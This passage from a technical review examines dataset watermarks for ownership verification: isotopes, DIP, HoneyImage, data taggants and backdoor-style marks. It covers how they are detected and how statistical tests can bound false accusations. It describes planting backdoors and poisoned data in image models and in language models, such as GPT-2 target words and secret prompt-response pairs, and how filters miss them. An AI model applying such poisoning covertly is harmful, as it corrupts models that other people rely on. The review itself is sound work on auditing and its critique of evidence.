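Overall accuracy changed by less than 1% even with half of the classes marked. The rates don't fall steadily as the number of marks grows, so crowding doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. On PubFig, the lowest detection rate came when only 10% of the classes carried marks. (The text of the paper puts PubFig detection at 98% or more throughout, which doesn't fit that result.)

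Several people may also mark pictures in the same class. When one CIFAR-100 class contained two to six marks, each on 5% of the class's images, the verifier detected 80% to 100% of the marks. A third party can't use the model's answers to tell these owners apart, because all their marks raise the probability of the same label. Each owner can still test for her own mark by comparing it with an unused one.

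Marks also have to differ from each other. Wenger and colleagues made pairs of increasingly similar marks by blending one picture into the other, and put the two marks in different classes. The model could tell them apart when the largest difference at any pixel was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but did much worse below 0.2. They conclude that marks can share up to 60% of their pixels. But the largest difference at one pixel doesn't show how many pixels match, so the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that fairly similar pictures can serve as separate marks.

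### Sunglasses as a mark

Someone photographed by a surveillance camera can't edit the picture, but she can wear something unusual. Wenger and colleagues tested this by adding photographs of ten people to FaceScrub, with a particular object appearing in 25% of one person's pictures (between five and eleven). For the test, they used photographs of people wearing either that object or a different one. Because these weren't copies of the same image, they had to use an unpaired t-test instead of a paired one, and they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

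| Object | True object detected | Other object wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 90% | 0% |
| Coloured dots on the face | 50% | 20% |
| White tape | 45% | 30% |
| Tattoo | 25% | 75% |
| Bandana | 0% | 100% |

Only the results for sunglasses are convincing. At a threshold of 0.4, at least three of five independent rounds would pass about 32% of the time if the objects had no effect, so 45% or 50% is not much better than chance. The bandana never did better than another object, perhaps because it sits at the edge of the face, where it has less effect on the network's output. Even for sunglasses, the experiment covers only five trained models, and ordinary sunglasses might also appear in other people's photographs.

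### What the trainer might notice

A person looking at the training images would see many of the marks, but two automatic filters were worse at finding them than random selection would have been. Wenger and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, two backdoor defences that look for training examples with unusual internal features. They used CIFAR-100 with a quarter of the classes marked at r = 10%, so 2.5% of all images carried a mark. Of the images that the two methods flagged, only 0.4% and 1.8% were marked.

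Adding random noise to the training images lowered the model's accuracy faster than it lowered detection. Blending pictures of traffic signs into every training image was a more effective countermeasure. At a strength of 0.2, this reduced detection to zero because overlays were no longer unusual, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by at least 5%, which many trainers wouldn't accept.

An owner who marks too much of her data can reveal that she has marked it. When Wenger and colleagues marked up to 90% of one CIFAR-100 class, the model's accuracy on clean images of that class fell steeply from about r = 60%. Overall accuracy barely moved, since the class contributes only 1% of it. The model had begun to rely on the mark as the main feature of the class, much as models do with unlearnable examples. This loss of accuracy might be welcome to a person who doesn't want a facial recognition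 model to recognize her, but not to an owner who hopes to license her dataset.

### When the interface returns only ranked labels

Many services don't return a probability for every label. At the time of the study, the face recognition service Face++ returned at most five matches, and Google's ML Kit returned five labels by default. Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure returned every match above a threshold the customer could set.

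The omitted labels matter here because the suspected label is wrong for every test image and usually has a low probability. Wenger and colleagues illustrate the signal with a rise in its probability from 0.01 to 0.10, but the dissertation's example is a rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³. An interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals would show both of the dissertation's values as zero.

Some interfaces return only the K most probable labels, in order. For these, Wenger and colleagues ran the t-test on ranks instead of probabilities and gave any label missing from the list the rank K + 1. If K is 5 and the true mark moves "dog" from below fifth place to third, its rank improves from 6 to 3. If "dog" stays off the list with both marks, both ranks are 6 and the pair shows no difference.

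Detection stayed high for every K that Wenger and colleagues tried, from 50 down to 2, but telling different owners' marks apart became much harder. They suggest that any learned mark disturbs the ranking, whatever its class, and that ranks alone don't show which label gained the most. They consider this a minor loss because an owner knows only her own mark and couldn't compare it with others anyway.

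The result for K = 2 also suggests that isotopes are less subtle than their description implies. In the published 2024 version of their paper, Wenger and colleagues call them a kind of data poisoning meant to change confidence scores, not to cause misclassification. But with K = 2, the test can detect a difference only if the wrong label ranks first or second on some images. A mark at b = 0.4 must therefore bring that label close to the top fairly often, and may sometimes make it the model's answer. Wenger and colleagues don't report how often that happens. They also didn't test an interface that returns a single label, where the owner would see no effect unless the mark changed the model's answer.

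## Marks built around a chosen output: mixed labels, hard examples and secret test images

The owner of an isotope can't choose how much her mark will raise a label's probability. The rise depends on the network, the other training data and the strength of the mark, and she can measure it only by testing the finished model. Three later designs start from the output instead. With DIP, the owner chooses the probability that the model should give to a false label. With HoneyImage, she looks for an unusually low loss on certain difficult images. With data taggants, she looks for particular answers to images of pure noise.

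### DIP's mixed labels

In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider a contributor who sells data through a broker. The broker may resell the data to model developers without telling or paying her, so she alters about 1% of it before handing it over. Their method, DIP, has a soft version for interfaces that return probabilities and a hard version for those that return only labels.

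For the soft version, the owner picks a target label t and the probability μ that she wants the model to give t on marked inputs. She adds the mark to some images from other classes and mislabels them as t. For each of these, she also adds 1/μ − 1 marked copies with the true label. If μ = 0.25 and t is "dog", a marked cat image appears in the data four times, three times labeled "cat" and once labeled "dog".

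No confident answer fits all four. The average loss over them is

average loss = −0.75·log p(cat) − 0.25·log p(dog)

which is lowest, at about 0.56, when the model gives cat 0.75 and dog 0.25. A model that gave cat 0.99 and dog 0.01 would have an average loss of about 1.16, because the single copy labelled "dog" would cost it 4.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of "dog" up to 0.25, and back down if it goes higher. (Wang and colleagues write the loss as a squared error, which has the same minimum.)

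Isotopes have no such ceiling. In the simple model with one weight for the mark, raising the probability of "dog" from 0.01 to 0.25 multiplies its odds by 33. The same factor would raise the probability of "dog" for a blurry cat from 0.10 to 0.79 and change the model's answer to "dog". DIP's correctly labelled copies penalise that jump, which pushes the network towards something closer to a fixed probability.

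If μ is above 0.5, most copies carry the false label and the model should answer "dog". Trouble starts earlier, because the learned probability varies from image to image. At μ = 0.25 the true label leads by 50 percentage points, but at 0.4 it leads by only 20. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and found that larger ones made the model more likely to answer with t. They recommend staying between 0.1 and 0.3. At the low end, t has less of a lead over other wrong labels, and each falsely labelled image needs nine correct copies. (The formula gives a whole number of copies only at values such as 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled 0.3 or 0.4.)

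#### Results with 1% of the data

Wang and colleagues tested DIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). They tried five marks: a white patch, a blended pattern, a fake reflection, a slight warping, and replacement by images from an unrelated dataset. They set μ = 0.25 and counted a success when t was the second most probable label on a marked test image. The success rate averaged 94.6% and was lowest, at 76.1%, for warping on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

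To check a suspect model, the owner compares the probability it assigns to t on 100 test images with and without the mark. All 15 combinations of mark and dataset gave p-values of 10⁻⁴ or less. The method also worked on GPT-2, a small language model, with a target word in place of a target label. The success rate there ranged from 72% to 93%.

The 1% seems to include only the falsely labelled images. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe the recipe as several marked copies plus one relabelled copy. On CIFAR-10, 500 falsely labelled images would then come with 1,500 other marked images, and r would be about 3.9% of the enlarged dataset. Comparisons with other watermarks at 1% would then favour DIP. Even so, most of the older watermarks in the comparison also passed at low marking shares when the owner could see probabilities. The main advantage of soft DIP is that the model's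 answer usually stays correct.

The copies may also reveal the mark. Trainers often remove duplicates, and nearly identical images with contradictory labels would look suspicious. If a trainer kept one random copy from each group of four, about a quarter of the remaining marked images would still be labelled "dog", so a weaker signal might survive. Discarding every group with conflicting labels would remove the mark. Wang and colleagues tried cleaning methods that look for unusual features or losses, but none that look for duplicates.

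They also checked for false positives. Using two of the marks on all three datasets, they tested marked models with an unrelated mark, then unmarked models with the right one. Every p-value for the soft version of the test rounded to 1.0, probably because this version checks whether the rise exceeds a margin, and models without the tested mark stay far below it. The test is therefore conservative, but a few models per setting are too few to measure a small false positive rate.

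#### The hard version

The hard version leaves out the correctly labelled copies. The owner gives each selected image one of two false labels, split in a ratio such as 2:8, which creates a backdoor with two targets. The owner then checks whether the suspect model assigns those labels to marked inputs, or assigns them in that ratio. This check needs only the model's predicted labels. On average, 88.3% of marked test images got one of the two false labels, although warped marks failed on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

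It is less clear that the models learned the ratio. Wang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between the planned and observed proportions. But at a ratio of 2:8, a model that gave every marked image the more common label would score 0.8/√(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.97. We would expect a model to do this if the false labels are unrelated to the pictures, because the best prediction for every marked image is then 0.2 for one label and 0.8 for the other, and the top label is always the same. The paper reports this tendency at a ratio of 1:9.

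#### Who bears the cost of false labels

Wang and colleagues argue that a mark doesn't have to be harmless. They say that unauthorised users deserve no protection and that authorised users will almost never encounter the mark. They add that a malicious contributor could plant a worse backdoor anyway.

The first point doesn't fit their own scenario, in which the broker cheats and the model developer is innocent. The argument also doesn't account for everyone who relies on the developer's model. Hard DIP exposes them to the usual danger of a backdoor. Soft DIP is less risky because it mostly lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, but it could still change the predicted label of an image the model was already unsure about.

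### HoneyImage and the loss on hard examples

In *HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025), the owner picks the images that are hardest for a model, alters each one slightly, and later tests the suspect model on the same images. The labels stay the same, and no common pattern is added. This is closer to membership inference than to a marked subpopulation, because the model only has to memorize particular images, not respond to a mark on new ones.

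Hard examples carry more signal because training on them changes their loss more. Suppose a model gives a picture's true label a probability of 0.05 if it wasn't trained on the picture and 0.90 if it was. Training on the picture then lowers the loss from 3.0 to 0.1. For an easy picture whose probability rises from 0.98 to 0.999, the loss falls by only 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two models.

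To find the hard images, the owner splits her data in half and trains a model on each half. An image's difficulty is its loss under the model that didn't train on it. She then trains one model without the hardest images and another with them, and adjusts the pixels of those images to widen the difference in loss between the two. She retrains the second model on the altered images and repeats the process 20 times. No pixel may change by more than 4 grey levels. (The printed update rule has a minus sign that would narrow the difference, presumably by mistake.)

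Zhu and colleagues compared 100 HoneyImages with 100 random images from ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. Training on an image changed the loss by 0.0001 to 0.1 for most of the random images and by 1 to 10 for most of the HoneyImages.

#### Comparison with older methods

In the main experiments, a third of each dataset was private. Infringing models were trained on all the data, and innocent models were trained only on the public part. The altered images made up 1% of the whole dataset, or 3% of the private part. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an image yields stronger evidence of training when tested on an infringing model than on an innocent one. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5.

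| Dataset | Best of three membership inference methods | BadNets (visible patch, false labels) | HoneyImage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.679 | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| OrganMNIST (CT scans) | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.913 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.574 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

HoneyImage clearly beats membership inference, including on CIFAR-10, but it beats the backdoor only on ISIC. The membership methods used random images, so part of HoneyImage's lead over them must come from picking hard ones. Zhu and colleagues compare HoneyImages with random images and with other ways of altering images, but not with unaltered hard images, so it is unclear how much the alteration adds. When the alteration was limited to one grey level, the score on ISIC was already 0.856, compared with 0.919 at a limit of seven.

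The signal carried over well to other convolutional networks. HoneyImages made with one small network scored between 0.964 and 0.970 on three other architectures, while BadNets ranged from 0.734 to 0.999. Zhu and colleagues didn't test transformers.

These scores are for single images. On ISIC, the method flagged 81% of the altered images when the model had trained on them and 13% when it hadn't. An owner with 100 images could easily tell 81 flags from 13, but the rates may be different for the model she is accusing. The test compares the suspect model's loss with that of the owner's reference model, and a better model would have a lower loss on hard images even if it had never seen them. The alterations also raise the loss of the owner's model in particular, so another model that never trained on those images may do better on them. She would be safer comparing the suspect model with several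 models that hadn't trained on her images.

Another drawback of choosing the hardest images is that some are hard because somebody labelled them wrongly, so a trainer who removes likely labelling mistakes would remove some of the HoneyImages too.

Zhu and colleagues report a "harmlessness" score of 0.95 to 0.99 for HoneyImage on the two medical datasets. They define harmlessness as an infringing model's accuracy on the altered images themselves. The model was trained on those images with their correct labels, so a high score mostly shows that it learned them. The paper doesn't compare how accurately models trained with and without the alterations classify new images.

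### Data taggants and random answers

An owner who uses DIP or HoneyImage has to estimate how a model that wasn't trained on her data would behave. With data taggants, she can calculate this because she draws the expected answers at random.

The data owner makes several secret keys, each an image of random pixels paired with a random label. If the label is "teapot", a model trained on her data should include "teapot" among its most probable labels for that image. She keeps the key images out of the dataset and alters some ordinary photographs of teapots so that training on them moves a network's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the key would. This is gradient matching, an idea that Zhao and colleagues used to distil datasets.

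The experiments in *Data Taggants* altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 photographs, for ten keys. Each key used roughly 128 photographs, which is a tenth of a class if every key has a different label. Each pixel could change by up to 16 grey levels. An extra term in the optimisation made the changes harder to see, but faint patterns remained in some photographs.

#### The chance calculation

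If a model never trained on the altered photographs, its answers can't depend on the labels the owner drew at random. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so each randomly drawn label has a 1% chance of being among the model's ten most probable. This holds however the model responds to noise, even if it returns the same ten labels for every key.

With ten keys, the probability of at least m matches is

P(at least m) = Σ C(10, j) · 0.01^j · 0.99^(10−j), summed from j = m to 10

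where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys out of ten.

| Keys matched | Chance of at least that many from an innocent model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.43% |
| 3 | 0.011% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

*Data Taggants* describes a detection rule that requires at least 10% accuracy on the keys and reports a false positive rate of 0.4%. With ten keys, one match is enough to reach 10%, but the reported false positive rate fits a rule that requires two matches.

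The calculation assumes that the labels are random, but the owner makes 20 keys and keeps the ten that are easiest to plant. If some are easy because networks already tend to assign their labels to noise, the labels she keeps are not quite random. She could avoid this by keeping all 20 or by discarding ten at random.

#### Results on ImageNet

In the main test, owner and trainer both used DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with the same image augmentation. The four trained models matched 87.5% of the keys on average, or eight or nine out of ten. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 64.2%, the same as without the alterations. With the same 0.1% of the data marked, two backdoor watermarks were never detectable, and isotopes had a detection rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 20%.

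The paper's headline p-value of 10⁻⁵⁹·⁶ combines all four models. An owner with a single suspect would get between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁷, which is more than enough. But she needs the list of ten labels, because the models' top answer matched only one key in ten, and an innocent model would do that well about 1% of the time.

Noise makes a better key than a real photograph because it has no natural label to compete with the assigned one, as "bridge" would compete with "teapot" for a photograph of a bridge. When the owner used test photographs with random labels as keys, the models gave the assigned label for only 27.5% of them.

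The method depends heavily on how well the owner guesses the trainer's setup. When the owner used simpler augmentation than the trainer, the match rate on DeiT-small fell from 87.5% to 32.5%, which is still significant. Photographs altered with one transformer often worked on a larger transformer. Among ResNets, they worked better on smaller networks. With photographs altered using ResNet-50, ResNet-34 matched 62.5% of the keys and ResNet-18 matched 55%, but ResNet-50 matched at most 15% with photographs altered using either smaller network. When the owner and trainer used models from different families, the trainer's model usually matched about one key in ten. *Data Taggants* counts this as evidence of robustness, but an innocent model would match at least one key almost 10% of the time.

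Wang and colleagues tested taggants on CIFAR-10 and concluded that they fail when the owner sees only the model's labels. But in one experiment that rotated or cropped images during training, models gave the expected label for nearly 40% of keys. With ten classes, a model that wasn't trained on the marked data should match 10%. Four matches out of ten would have a p-value of about 0.013 in a binomial test, and the same rate over more keys would be stronger evidence. Whether taggants fail with labels alone therefore depends partly on which test the owner applies.

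*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts the idea to sound recordings, altering 1% of the dataset. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues trained language models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training text. They altered less than 0.005% of the tokens, the word fragments that the models read, and detected the secret with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵.

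### Keeping labels and changing them

Of the three designs, Soft DIP takes the least work to prepare, since the owner only has to run an existing network over her images and group them by their features. HoneyImage takes 23 training runs: two to find the hard images, one to train a model without them, and 20 during the alteration.

| | Soft DIP | HoneyImage | Data taggants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | About 1% false | Unchanged | Unchanged |
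| Measured effect on clean accuracy | Down by up to 0.6 points | Not reported | No loss on ImageNet |
| Model output needed | Probability of the target label | Probability of the true label | Ten most probable labels |
| Images needed for the test | 100, with and without the mark | The altered images, 100 to 600 | 10 |
| Preparation | No training | 23 training runs | One training run (14–16 hours) and 2–8 hours of alteration |

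An owner who can't control labels can't use DIP. Correct labels alone don't make a mark harmless, as the questions about SubPopMark's patterns show, but taggants are more plausibly harmless than most marks because nobody is likely to send a classifier random noise.

False labels help a model learn a mark, because they leave a large error that the mark can correct. In *DWBench*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage for ten older image watermarks, all on CIFAR-10 with the same network. Nine of the ten methods verified correctly in all five runs when 1% of the whole dataset was marked, but only three did when 0.1% was marked.

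| Watermark | Labels | Verified at r = 0.1% | Verified at r = 0.01% | Loss of clean accuracy at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended pattern (Li and colleagues) | Changed | 100% | 100% | 0.6 points |
| Warping (WANet) | Changed | 0% | 0% | 0.8 points |
| Trigger with random wrong labels | Changed | 0% | 0% | 1.6 points |
| Spoiled features plus trigger (Tang and colleagues) | Kept | 100% | 100% | 9.3 points |
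| Gradient matching (Sleeper Agent) | Kept | 100% | 60% | 9.7 points |
| Radioactive data | Kept | 0% | 0% | 9.2 points |
| Isotopes | Kept | 0% | 0% | 8.3 points |

At r = 0.01%, only five of the 50,000 training images carry the mark, yet Li and colleagues' pattern and Tang and colleagues' method both still worked. In both cases, the ordinary features can't account for the label, so the model has to use the mark. HoneyImage's hard examples rely on a weaker form of the same effect.

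The last column shows a limit on marks that keep their labels. If the owner ties such a mark to one class, she can put it only on images of that class. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the dataset, so marking 10% leaves the model no clean examples of the chosen class. The loss of 8 to 10 points is close to what the model would lose by failing on the whole class. At r = 1% of the dataset, no method lost more than 0.8 points.

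Sleeper Agent succeeded at 0.1%, but *Data Taggants* never detected the same kind of mark on ImageNet at that share. These conflicting results come from different datasets, networks and tests. Ren and colleagues also found that many marks worked less well on transformers, where five of the ten methods failed even at 1%.

Scattering false labels at random, which its designers intended as a safer alternative to a fixed target, made the model react to marks it had never seen when several owners used the method. With five owners' marks in the training data, the model reacted to about 85% of test images carrying an outsider's mark, compared with 7% when there was one owner. The model had apparently learned to give wrong answers to anything resembling a trigger. With Li and colleagues' pattern, which ties each mark to a fixed label, the figure stayed below 8% throughout.

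## Which statistical tests turn a confidence gap into evidence

If a data owner adds her mark to test images and a suspect model's confidence rises, she has learned how the model responds to the mark but hasn't yet shown that her data caused that response. Dataset watermarks usually come with a significance test, and some of the p-values are very small, but many of these tests check only whether the model responds to the mark.

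### The paired test with a margin

*X-Mark* uses a common form of the test. The owner takes 100 chest X-rays that don't have the target label and makes a marked copy of each. She records the probability that the suspect model gives to the target label on both versions, and subtracts the clean figure from the marked one. She then runs the same kind of paired t-test as the isotope verifier, but takes a margin τ off the average difference d̄:

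t = (d̄ − τ) / (s / √n)

Here n is 100, s is again the standard deviation of the differences, and X-Mark sets τ to 0.25. The null hypothesis is that the mark raises the target label's probability by 0.25 on average. The owner accuses the trainer if the p-value is below 0.05.

The table gives the results for X-Mark and for SSCL-BW, the earlier watermark it builds on.

| Suspect model | Mark used in the test | X-Mark: rise | X-Mark: p-value | SSCL-BW: rise | SSCL-BW: p-value |
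|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked data | The same mark | 0.84 | 10⁻⁵³ | 0.87 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Trained on marked data | A different mark | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Not trained on marked data | The owner's mark | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.058 |

The two models in the last row responded strongly to marks that were not in their training data, and in both cases the average rise was above the margin. The test did not flag them, but only because 100 X-rays were too few to show that the rise exceeded the margin. The p-values imply that the differences had a standard deviation of a little under 0.3. With the same averages, about 110 X-rays would have been enough to wrongly flag the SSCL-BW model, and roughly 5,000 to wrongly flag the X-Mark model. Without a margin, the same X-Mark model would have had a p-value below 10⁻¹² even with 100 X-rays.

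X-Mark suggests that its marks resemble features that classifiers learn anyway. This is probably partly because it trains its mark generator to push a surrogate model towards the target label, using a surrogate that was trained without the marks. Other models trained without the marks should respond the same way.

A margin is sensible, but the owner needs to know how large a rise innocent models typically show, and she can't learn that from one innocent model. The paper's abstract claims a 12% reduction in the probability of false positives. That figure matches the drop in the innocent model's average rise, from 0.2925 to 0.2564, but an average rise isn't a false positive rate.

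### More images, smaller p-values

SubPopMark's Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests show how much a p-value can depend on the number of test images. When each of the two samples contains n images, a distance of d between their distributions has a p-value of approximately

p ≈ 2·exp(−n·d²)

Liang and colleagues don't state n, but the formula reproduces their p-values if they used about 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for CIFAR-100. All three comparisons below use datasets distilled to ten images per class.

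| Test set | Distance d | Reported p-value | Formula with n = 500 | Formula with n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, verification | 0.101 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| CIFAR-10, tracing | 0.108 | 0.0058 | 0.0059 | 9 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| CIFAR-100, verification | 0.108 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0059 | 9 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The last two rows have the same distance, but their p-values differ by a factor of more than 10²². With all 10,000 of CIFAR-10's test images, a distance of 0.108 would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, even though the models would be the same. Two innocent models that start from different random weights also differ a little, and with enough images that difference would be statistically significant too.

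SubPopMark's FashionMNIST reference models gained about six points from a marker that was not in their training data. With 10,000 test images, a rise of that size would have a p-value below 10⁻²⁹, so a very small p-value does not by itself show that a model was trained on marked data.

The p-values in these tests account for chance in the choice of test images. When the question is whether training on the marked data caused the response, the relevant unit is the model, and the owner has only one. Testing more images can establish that the model responds to the mark, but not what caused the response. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) makes the same point about tests for privacy leaks. If the test examples are fixed in advance, each trained model yields one sample of the test statistic, however many queries the auditor sends. The auditor can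 learn more from a single model only by choosing the examples at random.

### Comparing the suspect model with innocent ones

The direct solution is to train many models without the marked data and see how the test statistic varies among them. If the owner has N such reference models, she can calculate

p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

With 19 reference models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 999 it is 0.001. Sending more test images makes each model's score more precise but can't lower this minimum.

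In the CIFAR-10 example at r = 10%, reference models averaged 54.0% on the verification images, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, while marked models averaged 79.8%. SubPopMark's main comparison uses ten runs. A suspect model that scored 79.8% would rank above all ten reference models, giving a p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09. If the owner assumed that scores from models not trained on the marked data were normally distributed, the same ten models would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁶. The gap is large, but most of the difference between the two p-values comes from assuming normality, which ten models can't confirm so far from their average.

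Either calculation also assumes that a suspect model not trained on the marked data would behave like the reference models. If the suspect has a different architecture or was trained on better data, it may respond differently to the marker. The owner of a distilled dataset can train hundreds of reference models of various kinds, but she still has to guess which kinds to include.

SubPopMark's nearest-match rule also uses reference models, but its false positive rate isn't controlled and depends on which models the owner puts in her bank. Suppose the bank contains one innocent model and one model for each of ten users' copies, and the suspect's architecture is so unfamiliar that its nearest match is effectively random. The owner would then accuse an innocent suspect ten times out of eleven. Adding innocent models to the bank would lower that rate, but she couldn't set it to 1% or even measure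 it without testing the rule on further innocent models. With those models, she could instead rank the suspect among them and get a valid p-value.

### Why membership inference can't bound its false positives

A data owner cannot feasibly train reference models when the suspect is a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues first define what it would mean for such a model not to have been trained on the disputed data. Suppose the trainer collects a dataset that includes the disputed data, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove that data before training. The null hypothesis is that the trainer removed it. A test's false positive rate is how often it would flag models trained on the remaining data. To measure that rate, the owner would have to train such models herself, at enormous cost and without knowing the rest of the dataset or the training procedure.

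Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the rate from other data that the model can't have been trained on. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose that a model not trained on a certain article has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, each with probability one half, depending on randomness in training. On every other article it wasn't trained on, the loss is always 1. A test that flags a model whenever the loss is below 0.5 would wrongly flag half of all models that weren't trained on the article, but its estimated false positive rate on the other articles would be zero. The estimate is wrong because it measures how one model treats different texts, while the true rate depends on how different models would treat the owner's article.

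The comparison articles may also differ from the disputed one in content. If they were published after the model's training cutoff, they will mention later events, and the model may be less confident on them for that reason alone. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but it limits the owner to testing work from a short period. If the trainer collected her site's pages a year before the official cutoff, none of the articles she tests was in the training data.

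Unpublished drafts seem more promising, because an author can compare the published text with versions that might have been published instead. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites but not on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", so the comparison would wrongly suggest that it had trained on the novels.

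The argument applies to unmarked data in general, and better membership inference wouldn't answer it. A more sensitive score might separate members from non-members more often, but the owner still wouldn't know her chance of accusing a trainer who hadn't used her data.

### Drawing the mark at random

The owner can avoid the problem by providing the randomness herself. Before publication, she draws one item x at random from a set of equally likely candidates and adds it to her data. It might be a nine-digit number hidden in the code of a web page. Later she computes the suspect model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on x, Zhang and colleagues show that

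probability that x ranks among the top k ≤ k / number of candidates

In any fixed model, at most k candidates can rank in the top k. Since the owner drew x independently of the model, x is no more likely than any other candidate to be one of them. This holds for every innocent model, so it also holds on average over all possible training runs, and the test requires no retraining.

The model may assign unusual losses to some candidates. In the earlier example, the owner happened to be testing a text whose loss was unpredictable. If she draws from 1,000 candidates, she will rarely pick such a text, and the bound already includes the risk that she does.

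The proof requires that the draw be uniform and that it affect the model only through the marked data. A random number in a page's hidden code works better than a character's name because it is unlikely to spread to other pages, such as fan sites, that the model might also train on.

The same procedure works for a pattern in images. An owner could pick one of 1,000 patterns at random, mark her photographs with it, and later compare the suspect model's responses to all 1,000. She can use the 999 unused patterns to see how much the responses ordinarily vary from pattern to pattern, whereas the isotope verifier has only one unused mark for comparison.

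SubPopMark could also adopt this test. The owner would make 999 extra markers with fresh keys and never release them, which would take at most about 17 hours at less than a minute each. She would have to optimise them exactly as she did the released one, because raw noise would be an unfair comparison. The experiment with ten users resembles a small version of the test, but even ranking first out of ten gives a p-value of 0.1 for any one suspect.

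#### Testing a text watermark with a million keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Alice, the data owner, has a language model paraphrase her documents before she publishes them. For each token the paraphrasing model writes, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into a green half and a red half. The model favours green tokens, so the published text contains more of them than expected by chance. A model trained on this text also becomes slightly more likely to produce green tokens.

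To test Bob's model, Alice feeds it her published text, records its most probable next token at every position, and counts how many of these tokens are green. If the model was not trained on text marked with her key, about half should be green.

The usual calculation treats each prediction as an independent coin toss. With 1,000 predictions, 540 green ones would be 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 500, for a p-value of 0.006. But language is repetitive, so predictions may not be independent. If every four predictions effectively counted as one, the same result would be only 1.3 standard deviations above expected, with a p-value of 0.10. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the model, the documents and the key can interact in ways that invalidate the standard formula, even after duplicates are carefully removed.

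Their key randomisation test replaces the formula with a ranking. Alice scores the suspect model with her own key and with many other keys drawn the same way. If she uses 1,000 keys in total and hers has the third-highest score, the p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.003. If the model wasn't trained on her marked documents, her key would rank in the top three only three times in a thousand. Any oddity of the model or the documents affects the other keys' scores too, so she doesn't have to account for it separately.

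The experiments used a million keys, which allows p-values down to 10⁻⁶. Smaller p-values came from fitting a normal curve to the scores, which reintroduces an assumption about the shape of their distribution. For models trained on the unmarked documents, the p-values pooled over many keys were close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be.

Individual keys were less reliable. In a fine-tuning experiment, one of two keys scored consistently high even on models that had never trained on marked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call such keys "warm" and warn that they can cause false positives in a particular deployment.

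This is consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over the keys Alice could draw. If she draws a key that happens to score high on innocent models, the test may flag several that were built from the same pretrained model. Those results would not independently confirm each other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest choosing keys that score low on representative innocent models. That should reduce false positives on similar models, but it also makes the test somewhat less sensitive.

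### Publishing one of two versions

A data owner can make a separate random choice for each item instead of drawing one mark for all her data. In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) create two versions of each image, one by adding a faint pattern and the other by subtracting it. They choose the pattern so that a standard image network's outputs for the two versions differ as much as possible, while no pixel changes by more than 10 grey levels. For each image, the owner flips a coin to decide which version to publish and keeps the other secret.

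To test a suspect model, she gives both versions of each image a membership score, which measures how strongly the model's output suggests that it trained on that version. She then counts how often the published version scores higher. If the model never trained on her images, the published version has an even chance of scoring higher in each comparison, because she chose which version to publish by tossing a coin. If the model did train on them, the published versions should score higher more than half the time.

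If the published version wins on 60 of 100 images, the binomial p-value is 0.028. With 5,000 images, winning on 52% gives a p-value of 0.002. Here the owner can strengthen her evidence by testing more images on a single model, because a separate coin toss decided which version of each image she published. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) uses the same principle to measure how much a training procedure leaks. Each test example is included in training with probability one half, and the auditor's score is the number of correct guesses about which ones were included.

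The false positive rate is valid even if the membership score is inaccurate. A poor score wins only about 50% of its comparisons, so the audit misses models that were trained on the marked data. The audit therefore turns the methods that Zhang and colleagues criticise into a sound test by adding the random choice those methods lack.

#### Stopping early

Testing every pair can take many queries, so Huang and colleagues let the owner examine pairs in random order and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every pair would give her many chances to stop on a lucky streak, so they use a confidence interval that remains valid however often she checks. After each pair, she updates the interval for the number of wins she would find among all her pairs, and accuses the trainer once the interval's lower end reaches a fixed threshold.

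At the default settings, the interval may fail with probability 2.5%, and the threshold adds at most another 2.5%, so the total false positive rate is below 5%. Under the formula, an owner with 5,000 pairs needs to be confident that at least 2,638 of them (52.8%) favour the published version. This threshold is conservative, since 5,000 fair coin flips would produce that many heads only about once in 20,000 tries.

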